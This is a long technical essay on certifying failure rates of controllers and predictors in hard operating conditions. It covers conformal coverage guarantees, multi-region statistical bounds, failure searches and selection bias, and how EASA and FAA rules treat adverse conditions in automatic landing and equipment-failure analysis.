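In prediction, the input usually doesn't determine the outcome. For example, two stops from the same speed can have different lengths. The proof avoids this problem.

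1. Collect the outcomes that the method is least likely to cover, up to a total probability of δ. Call this collection B. It depends on the stopping distances as well as the speeds, so it isn't a group of inputs.
2. Draw an enormous pool of stops from inside and outside B, and imagine a world in which only these stops can happen, with B still having probability δ.
3. In this world no two stops have the same speed, so the speeds alone identify the members of B. B has become a group of inputs with weight δ, and the method must cover at least 1 − α of it.
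4. A modest sample from so large a pool almost never contains the same stop twice, so it looks like a sample from the real distribution. The method must therefore cover B equally well in the real world.

With α = 5% and δ = 1%, the method has to cover even the hardest 1% of outcomes 95% of the time, so its intervals must be about as long as those with 99.95% marginal coverage.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

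The impossibility results apply to guarantees for all groups at once. Separate calibration avoids them by fixing a short list of non-overlapping groups. But a single stop can be on ice, on a slope and at night, and splitting the data by every combination of conditions soon leaves too few points in each group.

Barber and colleagues give a method for any class of groups fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. For a new stop, it computes a margin from the errors in each group that contains the stop and has enough calibration points, then uses the largest margin. A night-time stop on an icy slope gets the widest of the margins for ice, slopes and night. This guarantees coverage in every group in the class that has weight δ or more.

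The width of the intervals depends on the complexity of the class, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, a quantity that also appears in multi-distribution learning. If the groups in the class can split almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, the bound in Theorem 2 applies again, under a slightly stronger definition of coverage. If the VC dimension is well below δn/(ln n)², the method's intervals are nearly as short as the best ones of the same form.

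The second condition is hard to meet for rare groups. With 10,000 calibration points and δ = 1%, δn/(ln n)² is only 1.2. The class of all discs in a space with two inputs, such as speed and slope, has a VC dimension of 3. Even if the unspecified constant in the theorem were 1, δn/(ln n)² would reach 3 only with more than 30,000 points. Barber and colleagues also warn that finding the largest margin may take too much computation when the class is large.

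*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes another approach, by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. Pointwise coverage is equivalent to correct coverage under every reweighting of the inputs by a non-negative function. Their method requires correct coverage only for a chosen family of functions. It uses quantile regression, which estimates a percentile of the errors as a function of the input. If the family consists of weighted sums of group indicators, such as one for ice and one for slopes, the method guarantees coverage in each group, even if the groups overlap. For richer families, it gives approximate coverage with a bound on the coverage error.

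Each function in the family also describes a change in the mix of conditions. For example, a function that gives icy stops five times the weight represents a colder place. The guarantee also holds there, just as the bound on V holds for any mix of regions.

Lee and Ren's own method aims for good coverage in most neighbourhoods instead of all of them. Its L^k guarantee is that the average of m^k is at most α^k, where m is the miscoverage in a randomly drawn neighbourhood of inputs, for example all stops within a certain distance of a random speed and slope. A larger k penalises high values of m more heavily. With α = 10%, the probability that a random neighbourhood has a miscoverage of 20% or more is at most 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

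If the miscoverage is m in neighbourhoods that together have probability π of being drawn, then πm^k ≤ α^k, so m ≤ α/π^(1/k). For a rare region with π = 0.01 and α = 1%, this upper bound on m falls from 100% at k = 1 to 10% at k = 2 and 4.6% at k = 3.

To estimate the average of m², Lee and Ren look for pairs of calibration points where both points lie in the same random neighbourhood and the prediction set misses both. A neighbourhood with 1% of inputs contains both points of only one random pair in 10,000 on average, so the method is better suited to broad neighbourhoods than to rare conditions.

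They note that the problem is easier when the data include repeated outcomes for the same input. Testers can get these from a simulator by running the same operating condition twice with fresh random noise. The share of conditions in which both runs fail estimates the average squared failure probability. If the braking controller's failure rate is constant on each surface, this average is 0.0016, and its square root is 4.0%, compared with a V of 0.535%. The controller would therefore fail a 1% limit on the square root.

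Certifying that limit at β = 0.001 takes 69,075 pairs with no double failure. A test of V ≤ 0.01% needs as many single runs, but the paired test tolerates isolated failures. A controller with the fault on ice fixed would pass about 80% of the time. Passing would establish that the failure rate on ice is at most 10%, which 66 runs on ice without a failure would also establish. Testing in pairs is therefore worth considering only when testers suspect failures are concentrated in some condition but do not know which.

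### When 99 points are enough, and for what

Mondrian calibration at α = 1% needs only 99 points per group, while a zero-failure certificate at ε = 1% and β = 0.001 needs 688 runs without a failure. The Mondrian guarantee is weaker because it averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, as does the guarantee in Mondrian predictive programming.

The margin is the largest of the 99 errors, and the true miscoverage exceeds 1% if none of those errors fell in the top 1% of the error distribution. For a continuous distribution the probability of that is

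0.99^99 ≈ 0.37.

The miscoverage averaged over all possible calibration sets is 1%, but for a single calibration set the true miscoverage exceeds 2% with probability 0.14 and 3% with probability 0.05. If the engineers calibrate three surfaces with 99 points each, there is a 75% chance that at least one surface has miscoverage above 1%.

Apart from this averaging, the conformal calculation is the same as the one used for the certificates. The largest error is the smallest margin that covers every calibration stop, so finding it is a scenario program with one design variable. For d = 1 and N = 99, Calafiore and Campi's average bound, d/(N + 1), is 1/100, the same as the conformal guarantee. If the margin is the largest of 688 errors instead of 99, the probability that miscoverage exceeds 1% is less than 0.001.

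Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general rule for the true coverage of split conformal prediction with n calibration points. When the errors have a continuous distribution and (n + 1)α is a whole number, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (n + 1)(1 − α) and (n + 1)α. Its mean is 1 − α, and its spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Engineers who want confidence in their own system can use this distribution to choose a slightly stricter level. With 5,000 points and α = 1%, the basic method sets a margin that 49 calibration errors exceed. For 99.9% confidence that the miscoverage is at most 1%, only 29 may exceed it, the same number that a designer may discard in a scenario program of that size.

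These calculations require separate data for fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both and still has marginal coverage. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial case in which, with probability close to α, the training set leaves the method with no coverage on future data. They expect the scores people use in practice to behave better.

### Where the analogy fails

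A prediction set can become wider when the input is hard. In the stopping example, separate calibration doesn't improve the model's predictions on ice, but a margin of 15.7 metres raises coverage there to 95%. Such a long interval may be of little use to the driver, but it still meets the guarantee. A fixed controller has no interval to widen, so if it fails in 40% of stops on ice, only changing the controller or where the car drives will reduce failures. Further testing can only measure the rate more precisely.

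Some robots act more cautiously when their prediction sets are wider. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide how far a simulated robot should stay from obstacles when its sensors are unreliable. Its method trains a small neural network to choose a larger clearance near obstacles and a smaller one in open areas, then calibrates the network's output. The standard method uses the same clearance everywhere. Across five environments, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials with the learned clearance and 87.8% with the fixed one. Compared with paths planned with no added clearance, its paths were 4.5% longer with the learned clearance and 12.2% longer with the fixed one.

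This is good evidence that adapting to the conditions can improve both safety and efficiency, but the coverage guarantee remains marginal. Kumar and colleagues add the same calibrated correction to every clearance, so coverage could still be low in narrow passages, for example. The guarantee also applies to the predicted clearance, whereas the success rate depends on everything the robot does with that prediction.

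Making a controller more cautious can make it less safe, even though widening a prediction set never reduces its coverage. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, study a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. An ordinary controller drives until a learned model predicts danger, and then a learned safety controller takes over. Tabbara and colleagues use conformal prediction to estimate how much the model overestimates safety, and subtract this amount from its predictions. A smaller α means a larger correction and an earlier switch.

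The violation rate did not fall steadily as α decreased. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this was because they ran only 50 trials at each setting and because early switching put the safety controller in situations that were rare in its training. At α = 6%, the version with the largest correction had a violation rate of 22%, the highest of the five they trained, and the version with the smallest correction had a rate of 2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution, since a large correction also indicates a less accurate model. All five did better than the ordinary controller alone, which failed in 46% of trials.

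Changing when the controllers switch also changes which situations the car meets, so the calibration data no longer represent them. Tabbara and colleagues therefore test the finished system again on N fresh runs. If k of them fail, they give the probability of a safe run a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For a fixed controller this probability is a single unknown number, but the distribution's limits are exactly the Clopper–Pearson limits. A system that combined all five versions failed in 2 of 50 trials, so the upper bound on its violation probability is 12% at 95% confidence and about 20% at 99.9%. The trials started from randomly drawn positions and speeds, so these bounds apply to the average over starting conditions, and the system could fail far more often from some starts than from others.

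## Choosing the regions

Per-condition certificates and group-wise coverage both need a list of regions, and that list can't include every possible set of cases. Any controller that ever fails has a 100% failure rate on the set of its own failures, which makes up 0.535% of stops in the three-surface example. Requiring a low failure rate on every set of stops would therefore reject every controller with V above zero, whether it has a fault on ice or its rare failures follow no pattern.

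Researchers who check algorithms for unfair treatment of social groups have the same problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, which they compare to overfitting. A guarantee for every region is meaningful only once the testers limit what counts as a region.

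### Four possible limits

One possible limit is that testers must be able to tell, before the car brakes, whether a stop belongs to the region. This excludes "stops in which the wheels locked", because locking depends partly on what the controller does. It does not always exclude the set of all failures. If speed, slope and tyre temperature together determine whether the controller fails, a long enough list of their combinations describes every failure in advance.

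Testers can certify a region that neither the car nor its driver can recognise during operation, because a simulator records the road surface even when the car can't detect it. Nobody can slow down or turn back in response to a region they don't recognise, but requiring recognition would exclude black ice, which drivers often can't see. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) similarly allows groups defined by attributes that the model does not use.

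A minimum weight does little by itself, because anyone can add successful stops to the failure set until it is large enough. The same reasoning is behind Barber and colleagues' theorem on groups above a minimum size. In the three-surface example, adding successful stops until the set has a weight of 1% gives it a failure rate of 53.5%. A minimum weight can also exclude a condition that matters, such as ice in a warm country. It is mainly useful when testers can't choose the conditions and would see too few runs from a rare region.

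The last candidate requirement is that the region mean something to an operator, as "ice" or "downhill with a full load" does. This is vague, but it excludes most failure sets because there are few short descriptions. Suppose engineers list 20 yes/no properties of a stop and define each region by the answers to one or two of them. That gives 800 regions, 40 with one property and 760 with two. An arbitrary set of failures is unlikely to match any of them.

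Regions defined by two properties may be too broad to isolate a fault. If a fault appears only when three properties coincide, any two-property region that contains it also contains stops without it. If the third property holds in half of that region's stops, a 1% limit on the region's failure rate allows a 2% failure rate among the stops with all three properties.

### Each region is an average

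The same dilution happens inside any region. Suppose that a tenth of icy stops are on a slope, and that the controller fails in 85% of those and 35% of icy stops on the flat. Then

V_ice = 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.40,

which is the 40% used so far. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) uses this decomposition for groups nested inside larger groups.

A certificate for ice therefore has the same weakness as a certificate for all stops. A 1% limit on V_ice allows a 10% failure rate on icy slopes, and a 100% failure rate on steep ones if those make up 1% of icy stops.

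Checking one property at a time can miss even an extreme pattern. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population divided equally by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive label to every black man and white woman and to no one else. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive label, so the classifier looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, even though no black women get a positive label and all white women do. In a milder example, the humanoid robot's separate results for running and for 15 cm stairs understated its trouble with running on those stairs.

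### The cost of splitting further

Testers could respond by splitting every region into small cells. Suppose they use grip, slope, speed, load and tyre wear, with four levels of each. That makes 4^5 = 1,024 cells. Dividing β = 0.001 equally among them, the zero-failure formula at ε = 0.01 gives

N_k ≥ ln(0.001/1,024) / ln(0.99) = 1,376.99.

Each cell needs 1,377 runs without a failure, which makes 1,410,048 runs across all the cells. If a simulated stop takes ten seconds, a thousand processors can finish them in about four hours. The same runs would take more than 13 years on a test track, at one stop every five minutes without a break. Adding a sixth variable with four levels raises the total to about 6.2 million runs.

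As with three surfaces, most of the cost comes from the number of tests, since dividing β only doubles the runs per cell.

Even a controller that fails only once in 10,000 stops in every cell, a hundred times better than the limit, would have trouble passing, because about 132 of the 1,024 cells would have at least one failure. The testers would need to allow some failures per cell, which would require even more runs. Each cell's failure rate would also still be an average over wind, road camber and everything else that the five variables leave out.

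### Bounds for overlapping regions

Overlapping regions can share runs, so one stop on an icy slope at night counts towards the certificates for ice, slopes, night and every combination of them. They no longer have to be separate cells, because dividing β equally among M candidates (the union bound) works whether or not the regions overlap.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) combines exact binomial bounds in this way, using the same set of random draws for every candidate. In its example, 300 draws without a failure and an error allowance of 0.025 give an upper bound of 1.22%. Dividing that allowance among 1,000 candidates would raise the bound to about 3.5%.

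The number of clean runs each region needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate regions. At ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, a single candidate needs 688 clean runs. Each region needs 1,353 if there are 800 candidates and 2,062 if there are a million.

Suppose a simulator sets each of the 20 yes/no properties by an independent coin toss. Each two-property region then gets a quarter of the stops, so about 6,000 stops are almost always enough to put 1,353 in each of the 800 regions. Splitting by all 20 properties at once would create over a million cells and need more than two billion runs. But the 6,000 stops give a much weaker result, because they only bound the failure rate for each pair of properties, averaged over coin tosses for the other 18, and the real mix of those 18 may be different.

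#### Classes of limited complexity

The union bound needs a finite list of regions, but some natural classes of regions, such as all ranges of speed, are infinite. Bounds based on the VC dimension can cover these classes. Applied to regions instead of classifiers, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which every subset can be picked out by some region in the class.

Ranges of speed have a VC dimension of 2. Given two tested speeds, a range can be chosen to contain neither, only one of them, or both. Given three, any range that contains the slowest and the fastest also contains the middle one. For regions on one side of a flat boundary in d variables, the VC dimension is d + 1. The class of all possible sets always includes the failure set, but its VC dimension is infinite.

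A low VC dimension helps because the class can pick out only a small share of the possible subsets. Ranges can pick out 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 subsets of 100 tested speeds, and a scattered set of failures will almost never be one of those 5,051. The proof can therefore apply the union bound to a finite number of subsets, although the class is infinite.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a bound of this kind for all groups and all predictors in a class at once. For a single fixed controller with no failures among the n_g runs in region g, it becomes

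V_g ≤ 16D/n_g, with D = 2 ln(3S) + ln(8/β).

Here S is the largest number of subsets that the regions can pick out from 2N points, where N is the total number of runs. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a later method for learning predictors that do well in every group, relies on the same theorem.

Because of its constants, this bound requires many clean runs for certification. With a million runs and all ranges of speed, D is about 68, and a 1% limit requires about 109,000 clean runs in each range. If the testers allow only ranges that start and end at one of 51 fixed speeds, there are 1,275 ranges, and each requires 1,399 clean runs. Any other range lies inside a slightly wider one from the list. If it makes up 90% of the wider range, a 1% limit on the wider range implies a limit of about 1.1% on the narrower one. A sensible finite list is often better, at least with one or two variables.

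Cherian and Candès get tighter bounds with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how far all the group estimates could be off together. They tested a prediction method with 90% marginal coverage on 4,000 artificial data points with inputs from 0 to 5, again using 1,275 intervals. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

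That confidence level is exact only in the limit of large samples, and the method works poorly when failures are rare. If no run in the data failed, no resample contains a failure either, so the bootstrap gives an uncertainty of zero. The binomial bound still accounts for uncertainty in this case.

None of these methods can make up for a lack of runs in a small region. With 50 runs and no failures, the binomial bound on the failure rate is 13% for a single region and 24% for one of 800 regions. Tosh and Hsu's bound is above 100%, so it gives no information. The first version of Cherian and Candès' method inflates the margin of error a thousandfold for a group with 1% of the data. They correct this by rescaling, but only for groups above a chosen share of the data.

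### Searching for regions with many failures

Testers can search for regions instead of listing them in advance. Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a model does unusually badly. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which a group is an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set threshold. Older methods group similar inputs automatically or try combinations of labels.

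One method for object detectors uses a language model to propose conditions such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each image region fits the condition. The method keeps the condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves, because a high error rate in a group can also come from careless grouping. In a benchmark with expert-defined slices, an average of 7.3 of the method's top ten results were correct, compared with 6.3 for the best earlier method. The benchmark replaced all predictions outside the known slices with correct ones, so real searches involve more noise.

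Adaptive stress testing searches for individual failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2020). The program chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and the simulator outputs whether the system failed. Failures that result from more probable disturbances earn a higher reward. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to ships, describes its use on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to search for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision.

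The search produces a single run, and the testers still have to work out which region it represents. Such searches tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, try to avoid this by favouring conditions unlike those already tested. Their method uses an easy-to-run simulator to predict where the real system will fail, then corrects the predictions with a few tests on the real system. In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to follow velocity commands, and a test counted as a failure if the average tracking error exceeded 0.7. Each search had 30 tests, ten chosen at random and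 20 by the method.

| Average tracking error | Tests reaching it, new method | Tests reaching it, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 or more | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 or more | 20% | 0% |

The experiment had only two repetitions, so the difference between 60% and 50% means little. The last row is more informative, because the earlier method found no severe failures in a robot that had them. The percentages aren't the robot's failure rates in normal use, because both methods selected commands predicted to cause failures.

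### Bias from selecting a region

Even when a search uses random runs, the failure rate observed in the worst region is usually higher than that region's true rate. Suppose the controller fails in exactly 1% of stops in each of the 1,024 cells, and testers run 50 random stops per cell. There is an 80% chance that at least one cell has four or more failures, an observed rate of at least 8%. Four failures in a cell chosen in advance would be strong evidence of a rate above 1%, since the chance of at least that many is about 0.0016, but such a result is expected in the worst of 1,024 cells. Another 50 random stops in that cell would produce an average of 0.5 failures.

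Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, observed this shrinkage in tests of a language model. They selected properties associated with errors using one half of the questions, then measured the same properties again on the other half. To see which differences could arise by chance, they shuffled each property's yes/no labels among the questions and recalculated the difference in error rates. They selected a property if its real difference was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

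In one test, the model had to look up a code in a set of linked tables. Six of ten properties passed the selection, with an average difference of 46 percentage points on the first half of the questions and 34 on the second. These effects were mostly real, since the researchers had designed some questions to require more lookups, but the first measurement exaggerated them. On LongBench v2, a public set of questions about long documents, one of 34 properties passed. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the first half but only 5 points lower in the second.

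Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they search a trial for patients whom a treatment harms. In simulations for *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), three search methods overestimated the hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, by 57% to 63% in the subgroup they selected. Estimates for the true subgroup were 5% to 13% too high.

Fresh samples remove the bias. The testers write down the region's boundaries, then draw new runs at random inside it and ignore the old ones. Because the new runs weren't used to choose the region, the ordinary binomial bound applies, however many regions the search considered. A single selected region needs 688 clean runs at the usual settings. If the testers select five regions, they divide β by five. If they move a boundary after seeing the new results, they need another fresh set.

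The alternative is a bound that already covers every candidate, such as the union bound over 800 regions. The testers may then pick any of the 800 after seeing the data, because all the bounds hold simultaneously. This also prevents the opposite and more dangerous mistake of using the bound for a single region to certify only the regions that happened to have no failures. A team that does this will issue false certificates at a rate higher than β.

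### When a search finds nothing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. A search designed for either of the first two doesn't estimate the probability of failure, even if it finds no failures. Its runs aren't a random sample from any region, so the binomial bound doesn't apply to them. Twenty random runs without a failure would only show a failure rate below 29% at β = 0.001. Twenty failure-free runs from a search that predicts failures well may be better evidence. How much better depends on the quality of the predictions, which is hard to judge from a search that found no failures.

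A search can also miss a real pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated their procedure with one real pattern added. When the true difference in error rates was 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. With 115 to 160 questions, the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for the procedure to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The procedure confirmed no patterns in two public benchmarks, but they state that this can't rule out moderate ones. The procedure also can't find a pattern in a property that nobody thought to include.

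More data would improve those odds, but computation also limits the search. Twenty yes/no properties define about 3.5 billion regions if a description can use any number of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst region among those described this way is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no fast method is known to work in every case. Practical searches use shortcuts that often succeed but can miss the worst region.

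If a search finds failures on icy slopes, the engineers can repair the controller, add "icy slopes" to the list of regions, and certify that region with new runs. Even if the search finds nothing, every region on the list still needs its own random runs.

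## Rules that test hard conditions separately

In some industries, regulators list hard conditions in their rules, so a good average isn't enough to comply. Aviation authorities do this for automatic landing and for equipment failures, and NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has done it for automatic pedestrian braking in darkness.

### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system flies an aircraft to the runway, often in fog too thick for the pilots to land by sight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits where and how hard the aircraft may touch down. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), manufacturers simulate landings with different winds, weights, centres of gravity, flap settings and guidance signals. They must show that exceeding any limit is "improbable" when all the variables follow their expected distributions. They must also show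 this when one variable is at its most adverse value and the others vary as expected. The accompanying guidance gives acceptable probabilities.

| Event at touchdown | All variables vary | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| More than 823 m past the start | 10^−6 | No limit |
| More than 914 m past the start | No limit | 10^−5 |
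| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| Load above the structural limit | 10^−6 | 10^−5 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground first | 10^−7 | 10^−6 |

The limits in the middle column apply to the average violation probability, V, while those in the right-hand column apply to a conditional probability, such as the chance of a short landing at the maximum permitted weight.

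The average limit alone would give much weaker protection. If V is at most 10^−6, the upper bound V/π on a condition's failure rate is guaranteed to be 10^−5 or lower only when the condition's weight π is at least 0.1. For a condition met on one landing in a hundred, the bound is 10^−4. The most adverse value of a variable is usually rare, so the right-hand column adds a requirement that the average limit does not already guarantee.

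However, the rule covers only one variable at a time. Suppose the centre of gravity is near its forward limit on 1% of landings. With the weight held at its maximum, a limit of 10^−5 allows an exceedance rate of 10^−3 when the centre of gravity is also that far forward. EASA asks manufacturers to simulate "reasonable combinations" of the variables but sets no separate probability limit for the worst combination.

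Under a separate rule for wind, the acceptable probability when a wind variable is at its worst is the average figure "factored by the cumulative probability of reported wind", which manufacturers read from a chart. The limit therefore depends on how common such winds are. The note doesn't specify whether to multiply or divide. Dividing by the chance of a wind at least that strong would fit the rest of the table, where the limit is looser when one variable is at its worst. If one landing in a hundred had a crosswind at least that strong, the limit would then be 10^−4. But this limit equals the ceiling V/π, so a system that met the average limit would automatically meet it for all winds of at least that strength taken together.

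The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, applies the same pair of numbers to faults in satellite guidance. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* sets a limit of 10^−6 for most touchdown events in fault-free conditions. If a satellite or a ground receiver has an undetected fault, the limit is 10^−5, and manufacturers may not count the rarity of such faults toward meeting it. They may count the chance that the ground station or the aircraft detects the fault, because detection changes what happens once a fault exists.

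The FAA adds a stricter test for the worst errors that could go undetected. If such an error occurs while everything else is normal, the aircraft must still be able to land safely or abandon the landing, unless the error is extremely improbable. This prevents a manufacturer from using the 10^−5 allowance to accept a rare error that always causes a crash.

### Evidence for the landing limits

No flight-test programme could measure probabilities this small. At β = 0.001, certifying a limit of 10^−6 takes about 6.9 million landings without an exceedance, and a limit of 10^−5 takes about 690,000. Manufacturers therefore rely on simulation. Each test with one variable at its worst needs only a tenth as many runs as the test of the average, so ten of them would roughly double the total. By contrast, each extra surface in the three-surface example needed a full-sized test because all the limits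 were equal.

Real landings check the simulator, and EASA notes that programmes of 100 landings are typical. 100 landings without an exceedance would show only that the exceedance rate is below 6.7% at β = 0.001, so the case for a rate of 10^−6 depends almost entirely on the simulator being accurate.

The evidence is thinnest in the hardest conditions, which test crews can't always find. EASA wants flights at the full steady wind the manufacturer wants approved. If that isn't possible, it may accept four landings at no less than 80% of that wind. These landings must show satisfactory margins and match the simulation, and simulated landings at the full wind must show some remaining margin. Four good landings provide almost no information about a failure rate, but they can show whether the aircraft is close to running out of control authority, the ability of its control surfaces to correct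 its path.

For high airports, EASA gives a scale for how far a manufacturer may extrapolate.

| Airport elevation to be approved | Lowest elevation for the test flights |
|---|---|
| 6,000 ft | 1,000 ft |
| 8,000 ft | 5,000 ft |
| 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft |
| 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |

EASA accepts simulator predictions of landings at a moderately higher airport, but not at the most extreme ones. The permitted gap shrinks from 5,000 feet to nothing as the air gets thinner. This rule is a cautious version of the smoothness assumption that testers might use to reduce the number of runs between neighbouring regions.

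In one case, EASA accepts a test in the hard condition instead of a demonstration of the probabilities. If a system displays guidance to a pilot who lands the aircraft by hand, and total wind strength is its most critical factor, the manufacturer can run 80 simulated approaches, all at the limiting wind strength, with wind from eight directions. The pilots may abandon at most 20% of them. This isn't a 20% failure rate, because an abandoned approach is usually safe. The test is much smaller than the one needed to demonstrate a probability of 10^−5.

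### Particular runways and operating limits

The averages in EASA's table cover all the runways an aircraft might use. A single runway has a known elevation, slope and approach terrain, so it is a separate region of the operating conditions. When manufacturers assess a particular runway, EASA allows them to use the looser limits in the table's right-hand column while the other conditions vary across their approved values.

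An aircraft may therefore be ten times as likely to land short at a difficult airport as it is on average. If an airline used the aircraft only at such airports, the airline's average could be 10^−5, even though the aircraft met the 10^−6 limit over the original mix of runways. For a rarely used runway, the 10^−5 limit is still stricter than the average limit alone.

When a system can't meet the limits in some condition, the manufacturer can exclude that condition from the approval. EASA requires manufacturers to establish any necessary limits on the variables and to enter limits on airport conditions in the flight manual. The FAA's sample manual wording permits automatic landing in low visibility only with headwinds up to 25 knots, tailwinds up to 15 and crosswinds up to 5. The sample aircraft may land automatically with its flaps at 20 or 30, but not at 25, the setting between them.

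An operating limit leaves the failure rate in the hard condition unchanged but reduces the condition's weight, ideally to zero. For the braking controller, such a limit would be a ban on driving on ice. A wind limit works because pilots receive wind reports before landing and can go to another airport.

The FAA distinguishes two kinds of wind figures in a flight manual. The winds used in the statistical analysis restrict low-visibility landings. Manufacturers list the strongest winds met in test flights for information, and these don't restrict landings. Another sample manual lists a tailwind of 30 knots and a crosswind of 24 knots as demonstrated. These figures show only that the system performed satisfactorily in winds of that strength during the tests, though a reader could easily mistake them for a certified range.

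### Equipment failures

Touchdown limits apply to working systems, except for the satellite faults. Separate rules cover equipment failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) gives guidance on showing compliance with these rules, though manufacturers may propose other methods. It limits the average probability of a failure per flight hour according to the severity of the outcome. The limit is on the order of 10^−9 for a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft, 10^−7 for a hazardous failure, and 10^−5 for a major one.

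The FAA defines these averages as the predicted number of failures over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly. A manufacturer could use this definition to make a dangerous fault look acceptable, by multiplying the fault's probability by the small probability of the conditions in which it matters. The guidance restricts this in two ways.

First, manufacturers should usually assign a probability of 1 to any distinct condition the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. Suppose a fault is catastrophic only in such a landing, and one flight in a hundred ends in one. If the manufacturer could multiply by that 1%, a fault with a probability of 10^−7 per hour would meet the 10^−9 limit. Because the condition is assumed to be present, the fault's own probability must be no higher than 10^−9 per hour.

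Second, if a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer may not average its probability over the whole flight. For example, a fault that can cause a crash only during landing might have a probability of 5 × 10^−9 per flight. If flights last five hours on average, dividing by five gives 10^−9 per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA tells manufacturers to divide by one hour instead, however long the flight is. The result is 5 × 10^−9 per hour, which exceeds the limit by more than the factor of three the FAA tolerates at this level.

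This rule limits the risk per landing, not the rate during the dangerous minutes. If the dangerous period lasts three minutes, the rate during it is 10^−7 per hour. Limiting the risk per landing makes sense because each flight has only one landing, and a passenger's risk doesn't depend on how many minutes the landing takes.

Flight length can be the hard condition. A slow leak may be harmless on an average flight but critical on a long one, so the FAA asks for a better model when the average flight length is misleading. For twin-engined aircraft approved to fly far from an airport, manufacturers must consider the longest flight with the longest diversion.

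### Conditions whose rarity counts

Appendix E of the FAA's guidance lists the probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. Ordinary icing has a probability of 1, so a manufacturer must treat ice as always present when calculating the effect of a failure. Weight and centre of gravity are also certain to be within their approved ranges, and the manufacturer assumes that they are spread evenly across those ranges.

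Other conditions get credit for being rare.

| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing from unusually large supercooled drops | 10^−2 per flight hour |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing | 10^−2 or 3 × 10^−3 per flight, depending on the source |
| The strongest gust the structure is designed for | 10^−5 per flight hour |
| Fire in a cargo compartment | 3.5 × 10^−8 per flight hour |

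If a failure is catastrophic only in a crosswind above 20 knots, the manufacturer can multiply the failure's probability by 0.01. In such a crosswind, the risk from that failure can then be 100 times the usual limit. With the lower multiplier, about 0.003, it can be about 330 times the limit. For these conditions, the FAA accepts averaging that it otherwise restricts.

The FAA requires either that the failure and the condition be independent or that the analysis account for their connection. Hard conditions often cause failures. If strong gusts make a part more likely to break, multiplying the average probability of a break by the average probability of strong gusts understates the risk of both happening together.

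Suppose any cargo fire would be catastrophic if the detection and suppression system didn't work. Fires are so rare that the system could fail in nearly 3% of them, and the probability of a fire multiplied by the probability of system failure would still be 10^−9. To prevent such weak protection, the guidance adds a minimum standard for protective systems that have no backup. Any single failure that disables the protection must meet the criteria for a major failure, about 10^−5 per flight hour, however rare fires are.

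The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, even if the failure's calculated probability is below 10^−9. This rule generally still applies when the failure is dangerous only in certain weather, unless the chance of that weather is extremely remote or the weather falls outside the normal flight envelope.

### Limits on risk given a hidden fault

A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a broken backup valve that the aircraft doesn't need until the main valve breaks. An aircraft with a latent failure can fly for months with less protection than its crew believes. The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments*, which took effect on September 26, 2024, treats flying with a latent failure almost like a separate operating condition.

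The rule applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. Two numerical limits then apply in addition to the overall limit of 10^−9.

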